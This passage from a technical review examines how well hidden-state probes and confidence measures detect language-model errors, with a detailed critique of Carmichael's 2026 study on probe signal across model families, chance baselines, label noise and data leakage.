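Both probes have a rank correlation of 0.8 with the loss, so they look equally good. Doubt has a rank correlation of 0.9 with the loss, and the best line through those ranks predicts loss ranks of 1.2, 2.1, 3.0, 3.9 and 4.8. Subtracting these predictions from the actual loss ranks leaves −0.2, −0.1, 0, 1.1 and −0.8. Token 4 had a higher loss than predicted from its confidence, and token 5 had a lower one.

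Probe B's correlation with doubt is 0.6, and the same procedure leaves remainders of 0.2, −1.4, 1.0, 1.4 and −1.2. Probe B also rates token 4 as riskier than its confidence suggests and token 5 as safer. The correlation between the two sets of remainders is 0.75, compared with −0.05 for probe A. Probe A follows doubt so closely (a correlation of 0.9) that nothing useful is left once doubt is removed.

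With a single control, a formula gives the same results directly:

r = (r_PL − r_PD × r_LD) / √((1 − r_PD²)(1 − r_LD²))

where P stands for probe, L for loss and D for doubt. For probe A, the numerator is 0.8 − 0.9 × 0.9 = −0.01.

Carmichael's probes learn to detect loss higher than MSP and hidden-state size would predict, so their training target already includes the same control. This procedure might create a signal out of nothing. To check for this, Carmichael trained probes on shuffled labels, and these probes had controlled correlations close to zero.

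A positive result has two limits. First, the test controls for MSP and the size of the hidden state but not for the rest of the output distribution, so a probe that had learned to estimate entropy could pass. Stricter versions also control for entropy or for a predictor trained on the final layer. Second, the correlation is computed over tokens at every level of confidence, so it could be positive even if the probe helped only when the model was already unsure and found no confident errors. Conditional AUROC addresses the second problem but not the first, so the two measures work best together.

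### Errors that only the internal monitor flags

*Exclusive catch* measures the practical benefit more directly. It compares two monitors, one based on confidence and one on internal signals, that each flag the same share f of all predictions. Exclusive catch is the share of all errors that only the internal monitor flags.

Any internal monitor can score above zero here, even one that flags at random. Let c be the share of errors that the confidence monitor catches, which leaves a share 1 − c. A ranking unrelated to both confidence and error flags a fraction f of whatever group one looks at, including these remaining errors. Its expected exclusive catch is therefore

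f × (1 − c)

Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers are wrong and each monitor flags 100. If the confidence monitor catches 60 errors, then c, the share of errors it catches, is 0.3, and 140 errors remain. A random choice of 100 answers would contain about 14 of those remaining errors, or 7 percent of all errors. An internal monitor with an exclusive catch of 7 percent is therefore no better than random flagging at finding errors the confidence monitor misses.

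Zero is the wrong comparison for another reason. A monitor that copied the confidence ranking exactly would flag the same 100 answers and have an exclusive catch of zero, although it would be much better at finding errors than a random monitor. The random monitor would have an exclusive catch of f(1 − c).

Carmichael calculated the chance level for GPT-2's next-token predictions, counting a token as an error if its loss was above the median. The chance level was 8.1 percent at a flag rate of 10 percent and 13.0 percent at a flag rate of 20 percent. The probe exceeded these levels by only 2.7 and 1.9 percentage points. For question answering, Carmichael reports exclusive catches without calculating a chance level, so we can't tell from those figures whether the probe added anything.

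Beating chance may not be enough either, because two monitors together flag more predictions than one. The operator could have used the extra checks on more low-confidence predictions instead. The chance levels imply that confidence alone catches about 19 percent of GPT-2's errors when it flags 10 percent of tokens, and 35 percent when it flags 20 percent. Two monitors that flag 10 percent each together catch about 30 percent of errors, while flagging up to 20 percent of tokens. If their flags overlap very little, the operator would do better with confidence alone. A fair test would compare the pair with a confidence monitor that flags as many predictions as the pair does.

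### Answer length and unreliable labels

All these measures depend on labels marking which answers are wrong, and the labels contain errors. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) shows that the effect of these errors depends on whether they are related to the score under test.

Label errors that are unrelated to the score pull every AUROC towards 0.5 without favouring any method. If a test has equal numbers of right and wrong answers and a random share e of the labels is flipped, a true AUROC of A appears as 0.5 + (1 − 2e)(A − 0.5). With 10 percent of the labels flipped, 0.90 becomes 0.82. But if something influences both the label errors and the score, the evaluation favours some methods over others, and collecting more data doesn't remove that bias.

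Answer length is the best-documented influence of this kind. Many evaluations mark an answer right or wrong by how much its wording overlaps with a short reference answer, often measured with ROUGE-L. If the reference is "1871", a correct answer in a full sentence has little overlap and may be marked wrong. The probability of a whole answer also falls with length, so the low probability appears to detect an error that doesn't exist.

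*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that the mean log-probability of Mistral-7B's answers to search queries had an AUROC of 0.85 with overlap labels, but only 0.58 when a language model judged the answers. (The paper calls this a drop of 45.9 percent, which is relative to the lower number.) Repeating the sentences in the answers raised an AUROC based on overlap labels from 0.85 to 0.96. For Llama-3.1-8B, however, the average AUROC of mean log-probability over three question sets was almost the same with either type of label.

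Length may also carry some real information about errors. When a language model judged the answers and the prompt included worked examples, the average length of Mistral's sampled answers predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.73 for semantic entropy. But Santilli and colleagues found that length did well with overlap labels and came last when language models supplied the labels. The two experiments used different models and prompts. Length belongs among the baselines in either case, because a detector that can't beat it has little demonstrated value.

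Using a language model as judge reduces the length problem, but it makes the labels depend on the judge's instructions. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) compared judges' labels with human labels on 900 answers. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Two human annotators reached 0.81.

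With one prompt, the judge was asked, in effect, whether the reference answer supported everything in the response. GPT-5.4 then marked 144 of Mistral's 300 answers as hallucinations even though the human annotator had accepted them, and kappa was 0.02. Many of these answers added true details missing from the reference. When the judge was told to count only contradictions and false details, the false alarms fell to 40 and kappa rose to 0.62. Claude Opus 4.7's kappa was about 0.7 with either prompt, so a strong judge may not need the correction, but one can't assume this.

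Label errors distort metrics most among confident predictions, where real errors are rare. In the table of 200 predictions, suppose 2 of the 96 confident right answers are mislabeled as errors. With the four real errors, that makes six apparent errors, a third of them false. A detector that ranked the four real errors above every right answer, but treated the two mislabeled answers like any other right answer, would have a conditional AUROC of only 0.83.

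### Overlap between training and test data

A probe's results also depend on how the researchers divide the labelled data. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) examines what happens when each question has ten sampled answers and the answers are assigned to training or test at random. With three quarters of the answers in training, the chance that a question appears on both sides is

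1 − 0.75¹⁰ − 0.25¹⁰ = 0.944

Although the test answers are new, nearly all of their questions also appear in the probe's training data. The probe may have learned that the model usually gets a particular question wrong, which doesn't help with new questions. Keeping all ten answers to a question on the same side of the train/test split prevents this.

Some benchmarks make the task even easier by including the answer. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) found in *PARALLAX* that four of six widely used benchmarks put both a correct and a false answer in the prompt. On one of these, HaluEval, a simple comparison of the words in the two answers reached an AUROC of 0.98 without using the model. A probe on hidden states may therefore score highly on such data by picking up differences in wording from the prompt.

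Results were mixed on two collections of free-form model responses. Two types of supervised probe reached about 0.91 on HaluBench, a set of questions from several fields. On RAGTruth, where models answer from supplied documents, all 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe RAGTruth as an unsolved benchmark for methods that use a model's activations.

That conclusion now looks too strong. *Grounding Probes* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.879 on 2,700 RAGTruth responses, using a probe on the hidden states of a small second model that reads the response. This probe trained on 15,090 examples. Hussain and Kantarcioglu had 500 in total for training and testing, so their probes may have had too little data.

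### Settings chosen after the results

The 0.879 figure is probably a little too high, because the researchers used the test data to choose how far to compress the hidden states. They also chose the weight for blending two scores on the evaluation data, and they acknowledge that a proper treatment would need a third set of examples. A few such choices are unlikely to explain most of the result with 2,700 test responses, but they could matter much more with 150.

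It is especially easy to choose a threshold on the same data used to evaluate it. Valjakka and colleagues measured the effect of doing this for overlap labels on Llama's answers. The ROUGE-L cut-off that best matched the human labels on the full set gave a kappa of 0.40. When they chose the cut-off on two thirds of the answers and tested it on the remaining third, rotating through the set, kappa was 0.35.

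For a system with a strict risk target, the bias is more serious than a few lost points. A threshold chosen on the test questions will always meet the target on those questions, if any threshold can. That would make it much harder to see the failure Phillips and colleagues found with Ministral, where the error rate on new questions was well above the target.

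## What do activations say about next-token loss once output confidence is removed?

Carmichael's 2026 study is the most thorough attempt so far to measure what a probe can predict about next-token loss beyond what the model's confidence predicts. In most of the models it covers, the activations contain a modest amount of additional information about the loss, but in a few they contain very little. The evidence that this information helps catch confident errors is even weaker.

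### Training and testing the probe

Carmichael runs a model over Wikipedia articles and records the loss, the MSP and the hidden state at every token. The rest takes four steps:

1. Fit a linear formula that predicts the loss from the MSP and the size of the hidden state.
2. Subtract the formula's prediction from the actual loss. Label the token "high" if the remainder is above zero and "low" otherwise.
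3. Train a linear probe to predict this label from the hidden state at one layer, usually between half and four fifths of the way through the model.
4. On separate text, calculate the confidence-controlled correlation between the probe's score and the loss.

Suppose the formula predicts a loss of 0.4 at an MSP of 0.90. If the top token comes next, the loss is 0.105 and the label is "low". If a token with a probability of 0.01 comes next, the loss is 4.6 and the label is "high". At an MSP of 0.20, the formula might predict a loss of 3.5. A token with a loss of 2.0 would then also get the label "low", even though its loss is 19 times that of the confident, correct prediction.

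The relationship between MSP and loss is curved, so a straight-line formula can't completely remove confidence from the labels, and the fourth step has to control for it again. Carmichael also tried a small neural network, which can fit a curve, as the control in that step. The correlation for Qwen 2.5 7B rose from 0.240 to 0.259, so the limits of the straight-line formula don't explain the result.

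Carmichael chooses a layer by comparing all of them using one random starting point for the probe's weights, then reports the average over seven other starting points at the best layer. The reported uncertainty in these averages is often within 0.01, but it reflects only variation in the probe's starting weights. Resampling the documents gave a 95 percent interval of 0.215 to 0.270 for Qwen 2.5 7B, which is a better guide to the uncertainty. Neither figure includes variation from retraining the language model itself.

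### How much of the signal is confidence

Adding controls shrinks the correlation a great deal:

| Controls | GPT-2 (124M) | Qwen 2.5 7B | Pythia 410M |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.514 | 0.650 | 0.175 |
| MSP and hidden-state size | 0.289 | 0.240 | 0.107 |
| MSP, size and entropy | 0.211 | 0.103 | 0.035 |

Controlling for MSP and size removes about 60 percent of the raw correlation on average across 14 models. Nearly all of that reduction comes from MSP. With size as the only control, Qwen's correlation is still 0.646.

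Adding entropy as the third control removes much of the remaining correlation. All three controls remove 59 percent of the raw correlation for GPT-2 and 84 percent for Qwen, so the probe predictions partly reflect the shape of the output distribution as well as its peak. The square of the controlled correlation is the share of the remaining variation in loss ranks that the probe explains. For GPT-2, this is about 8 percent after the first two controls and 4 percent after all three, and for Qwen it is about 1 percent after all three.

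Carmichael's comparisons between models control only for maximum softmax probability and model size, not for entropy. Someone who already monitors entropy would therefore gain less from a probe than those comparisons suggest.

The figures differ slightly between versions of the paper, but the differences don't affect the conclusion. The 23 April draft of Carmichael's *Architecture Determines Observability in Transformers* (2026) gives 0.282 for GPT-2 after the first two controls. Another earlier version gives 0.549 before any control, 0.196 with entropy included, and an average reduction of 58 percent over 13 models.

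Carmichael also looked for simpler explanations of GPT-2's signal. MSP, entropy, the rarity of the token and the distance of the hidden state from the average one together account for about two thirds of the raw correlation. Because these four controls overlap, the estimate averages over every order of adding them. How surprising each token is given only the token before it doesn't explain the signal either. The controlled correlation is already 0.19 at GPT-2's first layer, compared with 0.29 at the best layer. Much of what the probe uses therefore needs little processing by the model.

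### A control from the final layer

MSP and entropy only summarize the output distribution, so Carmichael adds a stricter control, a small neural network trained on the final layer's hidden state, which gives it access to essentially the whole distribution. If the middle-layer probe still correlates with the loss after this control, it captures information that the network didn't recover from the final layer.

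In the smallest GPT-2, the correlation between activations and next-token loss falls from 0.290 to 0.099 after controlling for output confidence. Across the four GPT-2 sizes, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, the correlation before this control hardly changes, but the correlation after it rises from 0.099 to 0.103, 0.164 and 0.174. Carmichael concludes that larger models discard more of this information about loss before the output.

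But the network could also have failed to find information that is there. When Carmichael widened the network in proportion to the model, the surviving correlation for the largest GPT-2 rose from 0.174 to 0.211. A wide network can compute everything a narrow one can, so a well-trained one should not have left more correlation behind. The increase suggests that the network's training limited the result, at least in part. On Qwen 2.5 7B, widening the network from 64 to 512 units left the surviving correlation at about 0.13. Width is evidently not the obstacle there, though a different design or more training data might still recover more information.

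### Three Pythia models with a weak signal

The most striking results come from Pythia, a family of open models that share their training text and general training method but differ in size and shape. Shape here means the number of layers and the number of attention heads, the parallel units in each layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. Carmichael tested eight sizes, plus a second 1.4B model trained on a version of the text without duplicates:

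| Model | Layers | Heads | Hidden-state entries | Controlled correlation | With final-layer control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 | 8 | 512 | 0.301 | 0.147 |
| 160M | 12 | 12 | 768 | 0.382 | 0.169 |
| 410M | 24 | 16 | 1,024 | 0.105 | 0.043 |
| 1B | 16 | 8 | 2,048 | 0.246 | 0.120 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 16 | 2,048 | 0.106 | 0.003 |
| 1.4B, no duplicates | 24 | 16 | 2,048 | 0.100 | −0.012 |
| 2.8B | 32 | 32 | 2,560 | 0.208 | 0.088 |
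| 6.9B | 32 | 32 | 4,096 | 0.240 | 0.110 |
| 12B | 36 | 40 | 5,120 | 0.238 | 0.097 |

The correlation is close to 0.10 in all three models with 24 layers and 16 heads, and between 0.21 and 0.38 in the other six. Carmichael calls the drop "observability collapse". Size alone can't explain it, because the 1B model has more than twice the correlation of both the 410M and 1.4B models. In the models with low correlations, no layer does much better than the one reported. A nonlinear probe reached only 0.172 on the 1.4B model, while the same kind of probe scored at least 0.254 on the models with a stronger signal.

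Even the weak models have a little signal. On the 1.4B model, the real probe reached 0.106, while the best of ten probes Carmichael trained with shuffled labels reached 0.051.

It is harder to show that the shape is responsible. No other Pythia model has 24 layers or 16 heads, so these data can't separate the effect of depth from the effect of head count. Learning rate and batch size also change with model size across the family.

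Carmichael supports the claim with an exact test. Eight models form 28 possible pairs, and the pair with 24 layers and 16 heads lies furthest below the rest, which gives a p-value of 1/28, or 0.036. But the 2.8B and 6.9B models also share a shape, with 32 layers and 32 heads, and would have supported the same kind of conclusion if they had been the two lowest. The chance that the two lowest models share a shape by accident is therefore 2/28, or 0.071. Including the extra 1.4B model lowers Carmichael's p-value to 0.012, but that model is nearly a repeat of one already in the test. It is good evidence that the 1.4B result is repeatable, but weaker evidence about its cause.

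### The signal during training

The Pythia developers saved copies of each model during training, so Carmichael could track how the correlation changed in two models with hidden states of the same width. The last two columns show perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better.

| Training step | 1B correlation | 1.4B correlation | 1B perplexity | 1.4B perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
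| 256 | 0.315 | 0.297 | 1,425 | 1,661 |
| 1,000 | 0.303 | 0.314 | 139 | 136 |
| 4,000 | 0.226 | 0.254 | 41.0 | 40.3 |
| 16,000 | 0.134 | 0.123 | 27.8 | 25.4 |
| 32,000 | 0.252 | 0.113 | 25.1 | 22.5 |
| 64,000 | 0.257 | 0.214 | 22.9 | 20.6 |
| 128,000 | 0.206 | 0.125 | 20.4 | 18.4 |
| 143,000 (end) | 0.246 | 0.106 | 20.6 | 18.4 |

Both models start with a strong signal and lose more than half of it by step 16,000. The 1B model then recovers, but the 1.4B model recovers only briefly before losing the signal again, while its predictions keep improving. The 1.4B model's architecture, with 24 layers and 16 heads, can evidently produce the signal, so its absence at the end has something to do with training.

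The same table is a reason to treat the final figures with caution. Carmichael counts a model as healthy if its correlation is at least 0.21. By that standard, the 1.4B model was healthy at step 64,000, and the 1B model was just below the threshold at step 128,000. The correlation can move by 0.1 between neighbouring checkpoints, and the other Pythia models were measured only once, at the end. The timing of the measurement could have put one model in the wrong group by chance, but this is a less likely explanation for three models that finish within 0.006 of each other.

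### The same shape with different results

If the number of layers and heads determined the signal, other families with the same shape should give similar results:

| Model | Layers | Heads | Controlled correlation | With final-layer control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 32 | 0.286 | 0.120 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 24 | 0.091 | 0.031 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 32 | 0.093 | −0.002 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 32 | 0.313 | 0.156 |

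Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B have the same number of layers and heads, and their hidden states all have 4,096 entries. Only Llama has a weak signal. Pythia's correlation is 0.240.

Within the Llama family, the correlation drops sharply between 1B and 3B, but those models differ in more than shape. Meta made both by cutting down larger models and training the results to imitate larger ones, and according to Carmichael, it used different large models for the two. The 8B model is from an earlier generation with a different training procedure.

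All five Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5B to 14B, have correlations between 0.21 and 0.28. At 3B, the lowest of Qwen's seven probes scored 0.225, while the highest of Llama's scored 0.102. Under the neural-network control for MSP and size, Llama 3B's correlation falls to −0.005.

Carmichael attributes the differences between model families to architecture and training procedure in combination, which is a fair reading of the data. The paper's title, *Architecture Determines Observability in Transformers*, makes a stronger claim. According to the paper's notes, a previous draft was called "Architecture Predicts Linear Readability of Decision Quality in Transformers". "Predicts" was closer to the evidence, but even that holds only within one training procedure.

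Carmichael reports that family membership accounts for 92 percent of the variation among 13 models. That percentage is inflated because three of the six families have only one model in the calculation, and a single model always equals its family's average. Carmichael acknowledges this and relies more on the comparison at 3B.

Some of the differences may also come from how much data the probes were trained on. The correlation for Qwen 2.5 0.5B stayed at about 0.15 until the probe had at least 450 training tokens for every entry in the hidden state. It rose to 0.215 at 600 tokens per entry and 0.248 at 1,000. Carmichael used 600 for this model and 350 for most of the others. At 350, the smallest Qwen's correlation would have been about 0.15 instead of 0.215. The Llama probes had more than a million training tokens each, which Carmichael considers ample, but that is only about 350 per entry,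 so a run at 1,000 would be a useful check.

Gemma 3 1B has one of the highest correlations in the study, 0.388, but a probe with random weights gets 0.213 on it, compared with roughly zero on most other models. Carmichael attributes Gemma's result to the unusual geometry of its hidden states and doesn't count it as a strong signal.

Instruction tuning did little to weaken the correlation. It changed the correlation by −0.009 to +0.097 in the Qwen models and raised it from 0.313 to 0.339 in Mistral 7B. The probe still seems to add information after the kind of training that makes raw probabilities less trustworthy.

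### A lost signal may mean better predictions

Carmichael describes training as erasing a signal that a monitor could have used. The theory of loss prediction suggests a more cheerful possibility.

Gollakota and colleagues discuss networks whose last layers produce both a prediction and an estimate of the loss on that prediction. Segment Anything, a widely used program for outlining objects in images, has such a loss estimate. They argue that the estimate should have little advantage over entropy by the end of successful training, because any advantage means that the prediction could have been better. Rabanser and Papernot restate the underlying theorem for a loss that is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, which is closer to what error monitoring requires.

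A weak controlled correlation could then mean that the model's probabilities already reflect most of what its activations contain. Several of Carmichael's results fit this. The signal is near its strongest at step 256, when the models can barely predict text (their perplexity is above 1,400). Carmichael also tried to preserve the signal while training Qwen 2.5 0.5B by rewarding the model for keeping it easy to read from one layer. The correlation fell from 0.126 to almost zero, and the model's predictions improved. Carmichael suspects that the model learned to earn the reward without preserving the signal. But the reward may equally have made the information easier for the model to use in its predictions.

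Carmichael's experiment on GPT-2 provides more direct evidence. Amplifying the hidden-state direction that the probe reads lowered the loss by 0.013 nats on tokens that the probe had flagged and by 0.004 on the others. Some of the information could therefore have improved the output, but only slightly. Removing the direction raised the loss by 0.010 nats, twice as much as removing a random direction and 1/57 as much as removing the direction that carries confidence.

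Other facts fit this reading less well. If the weak models had used their information well, they should predict text unusually well for their size, but the study doesn't show that they do. The 1.4B Pythia model has a lower perplexity than the 1B, but it is also larger. Gollakota and colleagues' theorem also doesn't cover rank correlations over a whole vocabulary.

Training probes on the loss itself, without removing the effect of confidence, in both the weak and the strong models could separate the two explanations. If the probes did equally well in both, the weak models' information would be in their output and none would have been lost. The low raw correlation for Pythia 410M, 0.175, is weak evidence that information was lost, because that probe's labels had most of the effect of confidence removed and so gave it little training signal for tracking the raw loss.

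### How many extra errors the probe finds

Carmichael also reports exclusive catches, which are meant to show how many additional confident errors the probe catches. But an "error" in next-token prediction is any token with a loss above the median, so half of all tokens are errors, including many where the model had low confidence. The definition of "confident" is also loose, because at a flag rate of 20 percent it covers any token whose MSP is outside the lowest fifth, which could include tokens with an MSP of 0.4 or less.

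GPT-2's exclusive catch at that flag rate is 14.9 percent (14.4 in an earlier version), 1.9 points above chance. Among 1,000 tokens with 500 errors, the probe would find about 75 errors that MSP doesn't flag, compared with 65 for random flagging.

For the other models Carmichael gives no chance level, but it depends only on the flag rate and the share of errors that MSP catches, which has simple limits. When half of all tokens are errors and each monitor flags 20 percent of tokens, MSP can catch at most 40 percent of the errors, and if it is no better than random it catches 20 percent. Chance must then lie between 12 and 16 percent. The same reasoning gives narrower ranges at lower flag rates, shown here beside the exclusive catches from the earlier version, all in percent:

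| Flag rate | Range for chance | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.5–4.75 | 7.3 | 6.1 | 5.9 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 8–9 | 11.4 | 9.8 | 9.7 | 8.4 |
| 20 | 12–16 | 14.5 | 13.0 | 12.0 | 11.6 |

Carmichael notes that at a 20 percent flag rate all models converge on 12 to 15 percent, and attributes this to a ceiling set by the structure of the errors. Chance alone would produce almost the same result. The probe does better at lower flag rates. At 5 percent, Mistral's probe exceeds chance by at least 2.5 percentage points, and Llama 8B's by about 1 point despite its very weak correlation. These gains are real but small, and many of the extra errors found may be ordinary hard tokens.

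### Questions and answers

Carmichael next used the probes on three instruction-tuned models answering questions. The probes had seen only Wikipedia text and had no training on the new tasks. Each answer's score was the average of the probe's scores over its tokens, and its confidence was the average MSP. The tasks were SQuAD 2.0 (questions about a supplied passage), MedQA (multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams) and TruthfulQA. The first three columns of figures give the exclusive catch at a 20 percent flag rate, as a percentage of all wrong answers:

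| Model | SQuAD 2.0 | MedQA | TruthfulQA | AUROC on confident falsehoods in TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10.9 | 13.4 | 12.7 | 0.499 |
| Mistral 7B | 11.0 | 11.2 | 10.9 | 0.568 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 6.6 | 4.1 | 13.1 | 0.556 |

Seven of the nine catch rates are between 10.9 and 13.4 percent. The April draft describes the highest of these as "13.4% of confidently wrong answers", but that is a percentage of all wrong answers.

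Chance could explain these catches. Qwen got 40 percent of the MedQA questions wrong. If MSP does at least as well as random flagging, the chance level for Qwen's exclusive catch of 13.4 percent is between 10 and 16 percent. That catch would beat chance only if more than two thirds of the answers MSP flagged were wrong. At a flag rate of 10 percent, Qwen's exclusive catch is 9.4 percent, just above the highest possible chance level of 9 percent. Carmichael reports that, at both flag rates, the answers MSP flagged were wrong more often than those the probe flagged.

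The last column, which matters more, shows that the probes barely beat guessing at separating false from true TruthfulQA answers that the models gave with high confidence. This is understandable, since training on next-token loss doesn't teach a probe to detect a learned falsehood that the model reproduces fluently. Carmichael accepts this as a limit of the method.

It also casts doubt on the other columns. Phi-3's exclusive catch on TruthfulQA, 13.1 percent, is among the highest in the table, but its probe is almost useless on the confident falsehoods in the same dataset. A probe can evidently have an exclusive catch of 11 to 13 percent and still be unable to identify confidently wrong answers.

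### Training on web pages mostly fails

A signal that belonged to the model should not depend much on which text the probe learns from. Carmichael checked this using C4, a large collection of web pages. All the figures are controlled correlations:

| Model | Wikipedia probe on Wikipedia | Wikipedia probe on C4 | C4 probe on C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.263 | 0.190 | −0.021 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.255 | 0.191 | −0.029 |
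| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.286 | 0.159 | −0.046 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.091 | 0.041 | −0.033 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.313 | 0.155 | −0.010 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.300 | 0.192 | 0.223 |

(The 0.255 for Qwen 2.5 7B and the 0.240 in the table of controls are separate measurements.)

Probes trained on Wikipedia keep about half to three quarters of their correlation when tested on web pages, which is good evidence that they have learned something general. But probes trained on web pages find no signal in five of the six models. Carmichael attributes this to web text being messier, which makes the labels too noisy to learn from.

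A correlation near zero can mean that the training method failed, even though the signal is present. In both Qwen models, for example, the Wikipedia probe reaches 0.19 on C4, but training on C4 doesn't find weights that do as well. The same could be true of the weak Llama and Pythia models. A real absence is still the more likely explanation for them, because they had Wikipedia text, where the method usually works, and trying other layers and nonlinear probes didn't help, but it is less certain than the word "erased" implies.

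The correlation for GPT-2's probe was 0.290 on Wikipedia, but only 0.086 on OpenWebText, a public imitation of the web pages GPT-2 was trained on, and 0.539 on Python code. Carmichael suggests that code has regular features, such as closing brackets, that make difficult predictions easy to recognize. Unfamiliarity may also play a part, since GPT-2 saw little code in training. Perez-Lebel and colleagues similarly found that unequal risk at the same confidence is mainly a problem with unfamiliar inputs. If unfamiliarity is the reason, such a probe would help most on text furthest from the model's training data.

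### Recent surprise, and the doubts of small models

Carmichael has published the code and results, and the experiments can run on a single powerful graphics processor. No independent replication seems to have appeared yet. The largest model in the study has 14 billion parameters, so it is an open question whether the findings hold for the strongest current systems.

Carmichael's controls don't include an average of the last few losses, which would be worth adding. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) distinguishes several quantities that a hidden state may contain, including the entropy of the coming prediction and the surprise of the token the model has just read. That surprise is the loss on the previous prediction, which is already known by then. It could still help forecast the next loss, because difficult tokens tend to come in runs, as in a list of foreign names. A probe that had picked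 up recent surprise would therefore improve on the current MSP, but a monitor could get much the same information from the average, without access to hidden states.

*Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (2024) avoids another weakness of next-token loss, which is that it depends on what the writer happened to put. The researchers compare a small model with a much larger one. If the small model is unsure of the next token and the large one is confident, they label the small model's doubt as a lack of knowledge. For instance, a small model might be unsure how to continue "Vänern is the largest lake in", although only one country is right. They then train linear and nonlinear probes to predict this label from the small model's activations. An odd word choice or a typing error in the text doesn't change the label. However, the method only covers tokens where the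 small model is unsure, so it leaves out confident errors. Labelling tokens where the small model is confident and the large one confidently disagrees would test those errors more directly than anything based on loss alone.

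## Can a probe on hidden states find confidently wrong answers?

A probe can find some confidently wrong answers if it is trained on labelled mistakes from the same kind of task. Carmichael's probes barely beat guessing on confident falsehoods, but they were trained without any answers marked wrong. Correctness probes are trained on such answers, so they are a fairer test of what hidden states contain.

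### From trivia questions to invented names

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True) and also an early method similar to the correctness probe, which was meant to predict from a question alone whether the model could answer it. For each training question, they sampled 30 answers. If 20 were right, the question entered the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". They then added a small output unit to a model with 52 billion parameters and trained it together with the whole network, whereas training a probe leaves the model unchanged.

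After training on trivia alone, the predictor had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions, but only 0.61 on guessing the last word of a passage and 0.62 on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Training on all the tasks except GSM8K raised the AUROC to 0.85 on the passages and 0.75 on GSM8K. These methods have continued to perform poorly on unfamiliar tasks.

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) did not change the model, but trained a separate classifier on its hidden states as it read or wrote a statement. The classifier labelled 71 to 83 percent of the test statements correctly, depending on the model, when half of them were true. The classifier can be very simple. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), linear probes and small neural networks had AUROCs within 0.01 of each other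 on all 12 combinations of model and dataset.

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, extended the method to long answers, where true and false details stand side by side. They asked models for detailed answers about people, court cases and scientific topics, then had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for each name, date and citation and label it as supported or not. A linear probe learned to score every token. The highest score within a name or date counted for the whole of it, because in "born in 2002" only the last digits may be wrong. The probe reads hidden states that the model computes anyway, so it can flag an invented name while the model is still writing. The AUROCs were:

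| Task and model | Entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Long answers, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Trivia, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Trivia, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

(The adapters are small trainable additions to the model's layers. They improve detection but alter the model's output slightly.)

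Entropy does much worse on long answers, probably because it also measures uncertainty about wording. Entropy beats the linear probe on trivia with the smaller model.

On long answers, the linear probe finds 59 to 65 percent of the invented items at a threshold that wrongly flags 10 percent of the real ones. In an answer with 40 real names and 10 invented ones, it would correctly flag about six names and wrongly flag four. Obeso and colleagues consider this too unreliable for practical use. When they made a system stop answering at a high probe score, reducing false answers meaningfully also eliminated about half of the correct ones.

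The labels are noisy too. When Obeso and colleagues planted errors in Wikipedia passages, their labelling method found 81 percent of them but also marked 16 percent of the unchanged items as false. The method counts an item as invented if the search finds too little information, so some obscure but real names may be mislabelled. A probe that reacts to obscurity would then be wrongly scored as correct for flagging them. The AUROCs also cover all names, including those the model wrote with low probability, so they don't measure performance on confident errors alone.

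### A test on unanimous answers

*Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) tested probes on confident errors using two sets of questions about company accounts. FinQA has about 6,100 usable questions that financial analysts wrote about filings by large American firms. A typical question requires finding two figures in a long excerpt and calculating a percentage change. TAT-QA has 1,138 usable questions, which are shorter and need less calculation. Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each wrote out their reasoning and ended with a number. A program marked the number correct if it was within 2 percent of the reference answer, treating equivalent forms such as 0.12 and 12 percent as the same.

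To measure confidence, Wang had each model answer again eight times and called the original answer confident only if all eight new answers matched it. On FinQA, the answers divide as follows, in percent of all questions:

| Model | Confident, right | Confident, wrong | Unsure, right | Unsure, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64 | 19 | 6 | 11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30 | 5 | 30 | 35 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58 | 14 | 10 | 18 |

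Between 15 and 23 percent of the unanimous answers are wrong, depending on the model. The share of errors that are unanimous varies much more, at about 62 percent for Qwen, 44 percent for Gemma and 13 percent for Llama, so resampling would miss most of Qwen's errors but few of Llama's.

The sampling settings made agreement more likely, as in Tan and colleagues' experiment. Wang used a temperature of 0.7 and sampled only from the most likely tokens, up to a total probability of 0.8, so all eight samples could agree on a token that had a probability of only 0.75.

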